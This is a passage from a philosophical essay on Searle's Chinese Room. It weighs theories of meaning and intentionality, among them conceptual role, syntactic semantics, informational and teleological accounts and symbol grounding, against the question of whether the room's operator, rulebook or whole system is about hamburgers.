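One reply, from Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is to tighten the standard by adding a "unity condition". A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so talk of its beliefs adds nothing. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The cases belong together because in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some.

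Dennett replies that the same thermostat could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so very little ties its "belief" to temperature. The more senses and kinds of action a system has, the fewer such substitutions would work without internal changes. This is a good answer about thermostats, but it is awkward for the 1990 room because, however rich its conversation is, the room senses and acts only through slips of paper.

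### Connections among inner states

Dennett's standard does not distinguish a system that reasons from one that holds a vast store of prepared answers if the two behave alike and are equally hard to predict by other means. Inferential role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, distinguishes them by what happens between the question and the answer. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) defines a representation's meaning as its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes the effects the representation would have in other circumstances. On this view, an inner state is the concept HAMBURGER if it plays that concept's role in the system's perceptions, other thoughts and decisions.

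In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer state might represent kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless". The state for "flightless" might in turn get its content from a negation attached to a state for "capable of airborne self-propulsion", and so on through a large network.

*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) argues for the approach using cases where what people's thoughts refer to isn't enough to explain what they do. When Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", both thoughts are about the same man. Only the first is sure to make him jump, because he might not know that he is Ned Block. Similarly, someone can believe that Cicero orates without believing that Tully does, although "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman. The thoughts in each pair differ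 in how they connect with the thinker's other thoughts and actions.

The approach could also explain how some representations have meaning without needing a reader, which Searle leaves unexplained. Block calls this meaning "autonomous" and attributes it to some representations in the brain. He calls the meaning of words on a page "inherited", because someone has to read them. These are close to original and derived intentionality. On Searle's view, as Block describes it, the most we can say about autonomous meaning is that it comes from the causal powers of the brain, or of something with equivalent powers, while a role theorist can say which powers matter.

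The operator has a state with the right role, but that state is active only when he works in English. The Chinese character leads him only to a page number and another character. The rulebook may record the inference that a burnt hamburger went uneaten, but it does not draw that inference.

Whether the whole system has a concept depends on how much of the concept's role one of its states must play. SAM's state for hamburgers was connected to its states for ordering, eating and paying, and "burnt" led to "not eaten". It had no connection to hunger or to the look of a hamburger, so it played at most a small part of the concept's role. The state in the 1990 room could have nearly all the connections that we can express in words, but none to perception or to actual eating.

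A common objection to role theories is that no two people have quite the same connections. A butcher, a vegetarian and a small child draw different conclusions from hearing that lunch is a hamburger. If every connection counts, they have different concepts, and if only some count, role theorists have to say which. Role theorists can reply that similar roles are enough, just as two maps can be useful for the same journey without agreeing about every street.

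It is harder to explain how a conceptual role could make a state refer to hamburgers. Block describes a teenager on Earth and her particle-for-particle duplicate on a distant copy of Earth. Each thinks "Michael Jackson struts", but they are thinking of different men. Their heads are identical, so what is in their heads cannot alone determine which man each one means. Block therefore separates a "narrow" aspect of meaning, which is in the head, from a "wide" aspect, which depends on what the words refer to. He proposes to explain the narrow aspect by conceptual role. A perfect rulebook might give the room's state the narrow aspect of HAMBURGER and still leave open whether the state refers to hamburgers.

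### Helen Keller and syntactic semantics

Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, argues that a system can do all this work with symbols inside itself. He defines syntax as the study of relations within one set of things, and semantics as the study of relations between two sets, such as words and what they mean. His theory, syntactic semantics, has three theses:

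1. A system can bring representatives of outside objects, and of their relations to words, into the same set as its representations of words. The link between a word and its meaning then becomes a link between two inner symbols, and so a matter of syntax.
2. We never have direct access to anything except such inner representatives.
3. We understand one set of symbols in terms of another that we already understand, until we reach one that we understand only in terms of itself.

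On this account, a system understands the word "hamburger" if it links its symbol for the word to another of its symbols, which serves as its concept of a hamburger.

Rapaport shows how this works in SNePS, a computer system for representing knowledge and reasoning with it. To store the proposition that humans are mammals, SNePS uses a node for each of the words "humans" and "mammals", a node for each of the corresponding concepts, and a fifth node for the proposition. The concept nodes have no content apart from their links. Rapaport finds something similar in a theory that people represent numbers in three codes, which are number words, Arabic numerals and a mental number line. The number line gives the other two their meaning, although all three consist of neurons firing.

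Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. In 1887 her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller grasped that the finger movements named what she was feeling. She later thought the key to her success was learning that "everything has a name". According to Rapaport, the discovery let her sort her mental concepts into words, objects and the naming relation between them. He thinks a computer can do the same and come to understand language as she did.

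By this standard, the operator has the concept but has not linked it to the character. The rulebook links nothing until somebody follows it. The whole system understands the word if the rulebook makes the system build concept symbols and use them to answer. SAM built and used such symbols in a simple way. Rapaport accepts the systems reply, so he does not count the operator's ignorance as an objection.

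The comparison with Keller is weaker than it looks, because she knew what it was to be wet and thirsty before she had the word "water", and water was running over her hand when she learned it. Her case shows that someone can learn a language through very limited contact with the world, whereas the original room has no contact with hamburgers at all. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, had already objected that an earlier argument of Rapaport's against Searle convinced only those who assumed the foundations of strong AI. Another critic said that Rapaport and Searle were using "syntax" and "semantics" in different senses, and Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, replied that this critic had misunderstood his theory.

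Rapaport's best reply is that the brain is a closed system too. Everything that reaches it from outside becomes neurons firing, and it can use only those firings to understand the world. This is true, but some of them happen because there is water on the hand. As with Block's teenagers, two brains or two computers could have the same pattern of inner links but different things on the outside. Rapaport accepts that his view may leave meaning partly indeterminate. Something would have to be added to his view to make the symbol definitely about hamburgers.

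### Thoughts with interchangeable parts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on the structure of thoughts, which he called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G*. For example, if you can think that the hamburger was burnt and that the soup was cold, you can also think that the hamburger was cold.

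The argument for this requirement is that having a concept as part of a thought means being able to use it in other thoughts too. If HAMBURGER is an ability that you use in thinking both that the hamburger was burnt and that it was expensive, you should be able to use it with COLD as well. If a creature could think that a hamburger was burnt but nothing else about hamburgers, there would be no reason to divide its state into HAMBURGER and BURNT.

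Evans had worked out the idea for language in 1981, using an example with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have a separate disposition for each sentence. Another might have one for each of the twenty words, and a way of combining them. Both would respond to the hundred sentences in the same way, but they would learn and forget differently. If you taught the second speaker a new name in one sentence, she could use it with all ten predicates, while the first would have to learn ten new sentences. If the second speaker forgot a name, she would lose all ten sentences containing it.

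A lookup table, which pairs each question with a prepared answer, is like the first speaker. Even if its answers are perfect, it fails the constraint because no part of it serves as HAMBURGER across many answers. SAM was more like the second speaker, but only for stories about restaurants. The slots in its script let it represent John or Mary ordering a hot dog or a hamburger. Nothing in the script would match a story in which the hamburger ended up on the roof, though anyone with the concepts HAMBURGER and ROOF can think of a hamburger on a roof. The 1990 room passes if it builds its answers from reusable parts instead of storing them whole. The thoughts the operator recombines while working on the Chinese slips are all about shapes. The rulebook has no thoughts to recombine, although the same characters recur throughout its sentences.

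Evans limited his generality constraint to predicates that suit the thing in question, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that the soup is a prime number. The constraint is harder to use for judging the room, because computers can meet it so easily. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) lists combining symbols by rule among the eight properties that make something a symbol system. The letters in an algebra exercise combine just as freely, without being about anything. A defender of Evans can accept this, because the constraint is only a necessary condition for having a concept, and a system that meets it may still have no thoughts about hamburgers.

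### Horses, and cows on dark nights

The obvious thing to add is a causal tie to hamburgers. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave an account of such ties in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them, because the number of rings depends on the number of years. Dretske made this exact with probabilities. Let *r* be a signal and *k* what its receiver already knows about some object *s*. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when

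P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

In other words, the signal makes it certain that *s* is *F* when it was not certain before. By the simplest standard of this kind, an inner state represents hamburgers if its occurrence guarantees that a hamburger is present.

Such a state is appealing because it can be about something without needing a reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a photograph of Turing, which is still of Turing even if somebody mistakes him for another man. This challenges Searle's view that a computer has only derived intentionality.

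It does not help the original room, though. The system goes into its hamburger state when a certain character appears on a slip. People write that character even in stories about hamburgers that never existed, so the state, like the operator's recognition of the shape, indicates only that someone has written the character. The ink in the rulebook stays the same whether or not a hamburger is nearby.

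A defender of the room could point out that its programmers had encountered hamburgers, so a causal chain leads from real hamburgers to the data. Many of our own concepts depend on such chains, including our concept of Cicero, whom nobody alive has met. But the room's chain runs through the programmers' thoughts, and Searle would say that it gives the data only derived intentionality.

The simple standard also has trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose a woman goes into the same inner state whenever she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night. The state guarantees only that she is seeing a horse or a cow on a dark night. If it represents what it indicates, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she is right even when she is looking at a cow. But she has mistaken the cow for a horse. The same problem arises if a bean burger in a dim restaurant sets off someone's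 hamburger state. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It matters because a good test of whether a state has any content is whether it can misrepresent, that is, represent something as so when it is not.

Dretske first suggested that a state's meaning depends on what it indicated while the person was learning to use it. If she learned from horses in good light, with a teacher to correct her, the state means "horse", and it is a mistake if a cow later sets it off. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if she had seen a cow on a dark night during the learning period, it would have set off the state too, so even then the state did not indicate only horses.

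Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later work, was asymmetric dependence. A state means "horse" if horses cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because horses do, while horses would cause it even if those other things didn't. If horses no longer caused the state, cows wouldn't either, since a cow causes it only by being mistaken for a horse. But if cows stopped causing it, perhaps because the woman got better glasses, horses still would. The state therefore means "horse", and it is an error when a cow causes it.

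This condition also gives an answer that Searle's opponents don't want when it is applied to the sealed room. Hamburgers affect the system's state only because people use a certain character to write about them. If people switched to a different character, hamburgers would no longer affect the state, but the old character would still trigger it. The effect of hamburgers depends on the effect of the character, so under this condition the state means the character.

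One problem with Fodor's condition is that the state might mean a shape rather than a horse. A horse and a cow may both trigger the state by presenting a large, dark, four-legged shape, and neither would do so if the shape had no effect. Fodor could answer that a whinny or a hoofprint can also trigger it, so no single appearance is essential. Critics also asked why the dependence should hold, since the natural explanation, that the woman mistakes the cow for a horse, already assumes what her state means. Fodor thought he only needed to state the condition in causal terms, not to explain why anything met it.

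Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, raises a problem for the view that representing something is just covarying with it, which means occurring or changing in step with it. Computational theories of the mind use representations to explain how people get into states that covary with the world, so the explanation is circular if representing is just covarying. A defender could reply that earlier representations, such as those of edges and shapes, explain how later ones come to covary with the world, but would still need to explain how the earliest ones do.

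### What a state is for

Mistakes are easier to explain if states have functions, because a thing can fail to perform its function. A heart that stops pumping is still an organ for pumping blood. The philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory of content on this idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). An organ's "proper function" is what the same organ did in earlier generations that explains why creatures with it survived and reproduced.

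In a 1989 paper, Millikan gave the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when they notice danger. Other beavers respond by diving. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so on her account the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms. Dretske's first account, by contrast, required the signal to be reliable.

Nobody inherits an ability to respond to hamburgers in particular, so the relevant history for that concept has to include learning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that a state comes to represent something when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. A child's inner state might come to control her reaching because it occurred when hamburgers were there and reaching for them got her fed. More generally, a state represents hamburgers if the system uses it as it does because that use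 worked in the past when hamburgers were there.

The operator has such a history for HAMBURGER, but handling the Chinese character has never helped him get food. The people who wrote the rulebook gave it its functions, and the same is true of SAM's inner states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dretske agreed with Searle that people use adding machines to add, but the machines themselves do not add. On Dretske's account, most states of AI systems are like counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. But the Encyclopedia adds that his account seems to allow an artificial system to have real intentional states if it acquires the right history by learning.

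Even Searle's story includes some history of this sort, because the programmers improve the rules until the answers pass for a native speaker's. They keep a rule if Chinese readers accept its answers. That looks like selection for pleasing readers, and it would work the same way if every hamburger were a thousand miles away. A defender could say that readers accept an answer partly because it is true of hamburgers, but the room's success has never depended directly on dealing with a hamburger.

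The best-known objection to historical theories uses Swampman, a character Donald Davidson invented in a 1987 paper. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks up, and by coincidence the tree's molecules form an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman could not be said to have thoughts or to mean anything by his words, because Swampman had never encountered the things those words stand for. Historical theories seem to imply that Swampman could order a hamburger, send it back because it is burnt and eat the replacement without having any thoughts about hamburgers, which many people find absurd.

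Millikan and Dretske accept the result. They hold that Swampman's heart has no function either, although it pumps blood, and that our intuitions about such coincidences are a poor guide to what thoughts are. On Dretske's account, Swampman would start to acquire a history as soon as he began to learn, though it is hard to say when during the meal he would first think about it.

The reply is more convincing for a book than for a man. If lightning scorched marks onto bark that happened to match a page of restaurant data, few people would say that the marks were about restaurants. Searle's view supports attributing intentional states to Swampman, since he held that exactly duplicating the causes of intentionality can duplicate the intentionality. A critic who objects to the room because it lacks a history therefore has a different reason from Searle's.

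### The dictionary and the robot

Harnad compares the room's isolation from the world to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more symbols you don't understand. This would be very difficult, but perhaps not impossible, if you already spoke another language. People who decipher ancient scripts have done something similar, and they succeed because they have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks you could never start if you had to learn Chinese this way as your first language. He calls this the symbol grounding problem.

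The operator faces the difficult version of Harnad's dictionary problem. With enough time and a great deal of Chinese text, he might work out which squiggle means "hamburger", but he would be relying on what he knew before he entered the room. If we leave out the operator's knowledge of English, the whole system faces the version Harnad thinks is impossible, with the rulebook as its dictionary.

A symbol is grounded for a system only if the system can use its senses to pick out what the symbol names, or can define the symbol in terms of others grounded in that way. Harnad says that just attaching a camera would not be enough. Saying that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way" leaves out most of what needs explaining, which is how the system picks out the objects.

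His model works in stages. "Iconic representations" are copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. By comparing them, you can tell two horses apart and judge how similar they are. To recognise something as a horse, you also need "categorical representations", which keep only the features that distinguish horses from things you might confuse with them. Names attach to these categorical representations and can be combined. If you can pick out horses and stripes, and someone tells you that a zebra is a striped horse, you may recognise the first zebra you see.

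Harnad does not think the first two stages have meaning by themselves. An icon of a horse does not mean a horse any more than a camera image does, and a set of category labels is "just an inert taxonomy" until the labels can combine into propositions. So his standard requires both a tie to the world and something like Evans's constraint.

Some of Searle's early critics had already suggested such a tie. In the robot reply, which Searle attributes to people at Yale, they proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk, hammer nails and eat. They said that this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would have genuine understanding and other mental states.

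Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of its computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera data reach him as binary numerals on a ticker tape, but in both versions he only gets more symbols to look up. He concluded that he has no intentional states of the relevant kind, and that the robot has none at all, since its wiring and program explain how it moves.

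This argument is convincing about the operator, who would not know that the numerals had anything to do with a hamburger even if one were directly in front of the camera. But the robot reply is about the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer "My old friend Shakey", while Searle, as the operator, would say he sees the same four walls if asked by telephone in English. Nobody would charge him with homicide if the robot killed people. Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between its symbols and the world, which does not imply that every link is wrong.

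Rapaport objects instead that more symbols are all any thinker gets. The signals the eye sends to the brain also come without a meaning attached. Searle can reply that the brain does more with its signals than carry out formal steps, and that its biology gives it the power to produce intentional states. That may be true, but it is a further claim about brains, and putting a man inside the robot does not support it.

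Harnad can also answer Searle by pointing out that the sensory parts of his own model are not symbolic, so turning the camera's output into numerals removes the parts that were supposed to do the grounding. But a digital computer can sort pictures of horses from pictures of cows by calculating with numerals, and a patient person could do the same calculations on paper. If such sorting is enough to ground a symbol, the sensory parts need not be nonsymbolic; otherwise, Harnad has to say what else they contribute. In later work he argued that even a robot with grounded symbols could lack the conscious feeling of understanding.

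The table shows how the candidates fare with the Chinese word for "hamburger". When he works in English, the operator meets every standard for having the concept.

| Standard | Operator | Rulebook | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | No: he acts only on the shapes | No: it does nothing | 1980 room: no, because the script predicts its answers as well. 1990 room: yes |
| Inferential role | No: the character leads him only to other shapes | No: it records inferences but makes none | In part: some or most of the verbal connections, none to perception or eating |
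| Syntactic semantics | No: he has the concept but no link to the character | No: it links nothing by itself | Yes, if it builds concept symbols and uses them to answer |
| Generality constraint | No: he recombines only thoughts about shapes | No: it has no thoughts | It passes if it builds answers from reusable parts, which is necessary but not sufficient |
| Information and causation | No: his state indicates the character | No: the ink does not respond to hamburgers | No in the sealed room; possibly in a robot |
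| Function and history | No: his use of the character never depended on hamburgers | No: its functions come from its authors | No for SAM; possibly for a system that learned by dealing with hamburgers |
| Grounding | No: only his English word is grounded | No: it is like the dictionary | No in the sealed room; yes in a robot that can pick out hamburgers, unless Searle is right |

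## Searle's standard: consciousness, and why he says inner symbols do not help

Searle would not accept any of these standards as sufficient, because he thinks something could meet them without ever being conscious. His own standard, worked out after 1980, is that a state is about something only if it is conscious or could become so.

### Wanting water but not H2O

Searle says that every intentional state has an "aspectual shape": it represents its object under certain aspects, and these are essential to its being the state it is. A thirsty child who has never heard of hydrogen wants water but does not want it as H2O, even though water is H2O. Similarly, a customer may think of the hamburger in front of him as his lunch without thinking of it as the thing the cook dropped on the floor, though it is both. Thinking of it in the second way would be a different thought, and would probably lead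 him to send it back.

The child's desire is for water rather than for H2O, but her behaviour does not settle this, because she would reach for the same glass either way. Searle thinks that facts about her neurons do not settle it either, because a list of cells and firings does not include the aspect under which she wants it. While she is thinking about a drink, the aspect is how water figures in her conscious thought. In dreamless sleep she still believes that water quenches thirst, though there is no conscious thought then, only neurons. Searle says the belief still has an aspect because those neurons can produce the conscious thought, which has one. On his view, a state that could never lead to such a thought would have no aspect and therefore no content.

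Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argues that all unconscious intentionality must be accessible in principle to consciousness, which he calls the connection principle. He opposes explaining speech and vision by unconscious rules that nobody could become aware of, and holds that no such rules are represented in the head. In his view, a neural mechanism causes the pattern of behaviour, and the pattern is useful to the organism. He compares this change in explanation to the way evolutionary biology replaced explanations that attributed purposes to nature.

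Role theorists can instead explain aspects through connections. On their view, the desire for water is connected with taps and thirst, the thought of H2O is connected with hydrogen and chemistry lessons, and these connections remain during sleep. The 1990 room could reproduce the difference in words. If asked in Chinese whether the child in a story wanted water, it would answer yes, and if asked whether she wanted H2O, it might answer that she had never heard of it. Searle would reply that the operator could hand out both answers without thinking of water under any aspect. That is true of the operator, but the role theorist is talking about the system, so the connection principle is most persuasive to people who already doubt that connections are enough.

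The philosopher Terry Horgan ties aboutness to consciousness more directly. In a 2013 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says the real moral of the Chinese Room is that original intentionality requires inner states with phenomenal character, meaning there is something it is like to have them. He adds that this character is "inherently intentional". The view has some appeal, since when you see a hamburger, your experience seems to be about a hamburger without anyone having to interpret it.

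The Encyclopedia describes a case that is awkward for this view. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You are in the right computational state for adding them, and you answer 12, but your conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If phenomenal character determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question and still gave the right answer. Followers of Wittgenstein would say that the experience is irrelevant if you use the words correctly, since other people taught us language by responding to what we said and did. Horgan could reply that experience and use never diverge so completely in real people, but he would then have to explain why they go together.

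### One more card

Suppose investigators open the room and find a card that the operator takes out whenever, and only when, a slip mentions a hamburger. The rules connect it with cards for bread, meat, ordering and eating. Rapaport could call this card the system's concept of a hamburger. For Searle it is one more symbol, because the operator recognises it by its shape and follows the rules, just as he does with the characters on the slips.

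Searle can dismiss any discovery like this with the same argument. In 1980 he wrote that whatever formal principles you put into a computer, a human being could follow them without understanding anything. If the investigators went on to find a thousand connected cards, or a diagram of the restaurant with a marker for each customer, we could still imagine the man using them without knowing that they have anything to do with lunch.

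This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a card is about hamburgers because a programmer labelled it "hamburger". It is less effective against the systems reply, because it again infers what the system lacks from what the operator doesn't know. It may also prove too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that the same reasoning would show that brains cannot understand, since they work by changing concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves. By that reasoning, even a neuron that fired only when a person thought about hamburgers would not be about hamburgers.

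Searle answers that we already know brains cause minds, so we don't need the cell as proof. But this shows how little weight he gives to inner evidence, even in our own case. The surgeon can say that the neuron has something to do with hamburgers because she can ask a conscious patient what he is thinking about, whereas on Searle's view the investigators have nobody to ask about the card.

### The wall that runs WordStar

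In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, Searle made a more radical claim. He had originally assumed that a computer manipulates symbols and argued that those symbols do not determine what they mean. He now argued that a computer has symbols only relative to someone who treats its physical states as symbols. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes the two claims in this way. In The New York Review of Books, Searle called the new point a natural extension of the Chinese Room.

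Searle started from the fact that you can make a computer out of almost anything. Its 0s and 1s may be two voltages, but Block had described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested a group of trained pigeons. Searle observed that nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer needs only states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and you can treat anything that way. He concluded that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

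Preston separates the argument that computation is trivial, because everything computes, from the argument that computation depends on an observer. Searle thought the second was more fundamental. He admitted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought the observer would still be needed. He wrote that we might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but that they function as chairs only relative to people who use or regard them as chairs.

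Chalmers, Block and Haugeland answer the first argument with a stricter definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. They say that to run a program, a system must do more than pass through a matching series of states. It must also be true that it would have followed the program if things had gone differently. The two conditions can be written like this:

1. **Matching:** the states the system actually went through, *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, correspond in order to the program's states *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ.
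2. **Counterfactual support:** for every program state *s* and input *i*, if the system were in a state corresponding to *s* and received *i*, it would go into a state corresponding to the one the program prescribes.

With enough molecules, you can find a pattern in the wall that matches a run of WordStar after the run has happened. But if the typist had pressed Q instead of H, WordStar would have shown a Q on the screen, and nothing ensures that the pattern in the wall would have changed to match. The Chinese Room meets both conditions. If the slip had asked about the soup, the operator would have turned to a different page. Haugeland adds that a system must be able to write and read back its symbols reliably, which also excludes a chance pattern of molecules.

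In reply to the second argument, Georges Rey says that although physics does not define what it is to be a 1, it does not follow that being a 1 depends on an observer. Physics does not define what it is to be a kidney either, and being a kidney does not depend on an observer. He also points out that symbols can have meanings even if a program specifies them only by their form, just as books are about something even if a librarian shelves them by the letters on their spines.

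Searle could insist that which voltage counts as 1 is only a convention. But if engineers swapped the labels, every input would still lead to the same output through the same physical states. His opponents care about this organisation, so they could make their claim about it and let him keep the word "computation" for things that have users. Searle anticipated something like this and replied that a physical state is computational only relative to a role someone assigns to it, but this does not answer opponents who no longer need to call it computational.

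Searle grants that a program really operates, independently of any outside observer, when a human consciously follows its rules, as the operator does in the room. So even if his argument works against electronic computers, it doesn't count against the room.

The counterfactual reply also explains the error in Chalmers's parody, in which no recipe can produce a crumbly cake because recipes are only syntax. When someone follows a recipe, it organises flour, butter and heat, just as a program organises the causes and effects in the machine that runs it.

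But the parody does not show that a program can produce understanding. If you follow a cake recipe with sand instead of flour, you will not get cake, because the result depends on the ingredients as well as the steps. Searle thinks understanding also depends on what a system is made of, while his opponents think it is more like sorting a list, which you can do with cards or with electrons. Dennett described Searle's view as the claim that you cannot give a material object the power to produce mental phenomena just by reorganising which of its states lead to which. Dennett believed that such reorganisation was exactly what could give something a mind, though he thought it unlikely that anything but an organic brain could in fact run the right programs.

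### Having a thought and being aware of it

Dennett also accused Searle of confusing the claim that you cannot get meaning from syntax with the claim that you cannot get consciousness of meaning from syntax. The operator's report that the characters mean nothing to him is evidence about what he is aware of, but people often act on beliefs they have not noticed. A waiter may take two menus to the table by the window because he believes the regulars are coming, without thinking about them.

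The connection principle gives Searle an answer. The waiter would recognise his belief if someone asked him about it, but the operator could not work out by reflection that the squiggle means "hamburger". This answer depends on how strictly we take "in principle". Fodor and Lepore's *What Is The Connection Principle?* quotes a passage from Searle's 1992 book in which he allows that an unconscious state may be "perhaps impossible to bring to consciousness for various reasons" and still be the sort of thing that could have been conscious. A critic could then say that the operator understands Chinese but something prevents him from becoming aware of it. To reply, Searle would need a way to tell whether the operator's understanding is blocked from consciousness or absent.

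Fodor and Lepore argue that Searle has not stated the principle in a form that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. On a weak reading, it requires only that a thought of the same type could be conscious in somebody. This does not conflict with linguistics, because linguists consciously think about the rules they say children follow unconsciously. On a strong reading, it requires that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt this because becoming conscious can change what a state does. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, for example, your wrong guesses often have its first letter and its number of syllables. Once you remember the word, you can say it. If a state's effects are part of what makes it that state, the conscious state may be a different one. They compare a shout and a whisper, which can have the same content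 even though the shout could not have been a whisper.

They admit that this is a technical objection. They also complain that Searle doesn't explain why consciousness, rather than relative humidity or the time of day, should make intentionality original. This is a little unfair, because Searle's reason is supposed to be aspectual shape. But they are right that appealing to aspectual shape does not explain how consciousness gives a state its aspect.

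Even so, their objection does little to help a defender of the room, because Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that something incapable of any conscious state could not have intentional states. They point out that cognitive science doesn't need a creature that has intentional states but can never be conscious, since the people it studies are conscious at least some of the time. If the room's system (leaving aside the operator's own mind) can never be conscious, then it plausibly has no intentional states. You could therefore reject Searle's principle for the rules of English grammar and still deny that the system has a thought about a hamburger.

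### Water pipes and replaced neurons

In the brain simulator reply, which Searle attributes to people at Berkeley and M.I.T., the program reproduces the sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story and answering questions about it. It contains no restaurant script. Supporters say that if this machine does not understand the story, we would have to deny that the Chinese speaker understands it.

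Searle found this an odd reply from supporters of Strong AI, because he had thought their whole idea was that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagined the man operating valves in a system of water pipes instead of shuffling symbols, with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. An English book tells the man which valves to turn, and the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the formal pattern of the neuron firings but leave out what matters about the brain, its power to produce intentional states.

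The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument no longer relies on the man's failure to understand. He only keeps the water moving, so the argument relies on our feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything. Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling when he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until you could walk into it as into a mill. He wrote that you would see parts pushing one another and never anything to explain a perception. But you could also walk around in an enlarged brain without seeing a perception.

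The Churchlands used another imaginary room to warn against relying on such feelings. In it, someone waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false, but the experiment makes it look obvious. Searle replied that electromagnetism explains light by physical causes, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers. His point is fair for symbols considered abstractly, but the pipes contain real water, and its movements have causes and effects arranged like those in a brain.

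Searle argues more broadly that a simulation is not the real thing. A computer model of digestion will not digest a pizza, and a model of burning petrol will not move a car. His critics can answer that a simulated pocket calculator really adds up a restaurant bill. They disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or more like adding up a bill.

Gradual replacement makes this question harder for Searle. Pylyshyn asked in 1980 what would happen if chips replaced your brain cells one by one, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He suggested that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep speaking as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it. In the Encyclopedia's version, surgeons give a patient artificial neurons that Searle controls by radio from the Chinese Room. When a light shows that a neuron has received a signal, he works the switches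 as his instructions require. The patient and the rest of the patient's brain carry on as before. Chalmers argues that if you could change one system into another in this way, or switch back and forth between flesh and silicon, it is implausible that only one has a basic mental property.

Gradual change alone does not prove this, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. Searle also does not have to say that the chips would fail, since he thought it an open question whether silicon could support thought. The bigger difficulty is that the patient could never report a loss. If the word "hamburger" lost its meaning for him, he would still tell his doctors that he understood it, because his natural and artificial neurons would produce the same answers as before.

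### Other minds

According to the other minds reply, you know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, you should credit it with understanding too. Searle answered that the problem is what I attribute to other people when I say they have cognitive states, not how I know they have them. He argued that I can't be attributing just computational processes and their output, because these can exist without the cognitive state. He added that it was no answer to "feign anesthesia", since a science of the mind presupposes that mental states are real and knowable, just as physics presupposes that physical objects are.

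Searle is right that evidence of understanding is not understanding itself. But his opponents deny that the right processes can occur without understanding, and his only support for the claim that they can is the thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks how his answer would apply to aliens who spoke our language. We could not just presuppose that they had minds like ours, and it might be unwise to risk offending them by waiting for a brain scan before we accepted that they understood.

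The Encyclopedia also raises a worry about evolution. Zombies are hypothetical creatures that behave exactly as we do but are never conscious, so by Searle's standard they understand nothing. Since no predator, mate or fellow tribe member could tell them from us, natural selection could not have favoured real understanding over the zombies' imitation of it.

This doesn't refute Searle. Natural selection can preserve a feature that accompanies something useful, as the thump of the heart accompanies pumping. If human brains can produce intelligent behaviour only through conscious understanding, selection for the behaviour would have preserved the understanding too. But Searle cannot say that real understanding gave our ancestors an advantage over zombies. Nor could we learn from evolutionary history whether a machine that behaved like us understood or produced the same behaviour without understanding.

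### What could count as evidence

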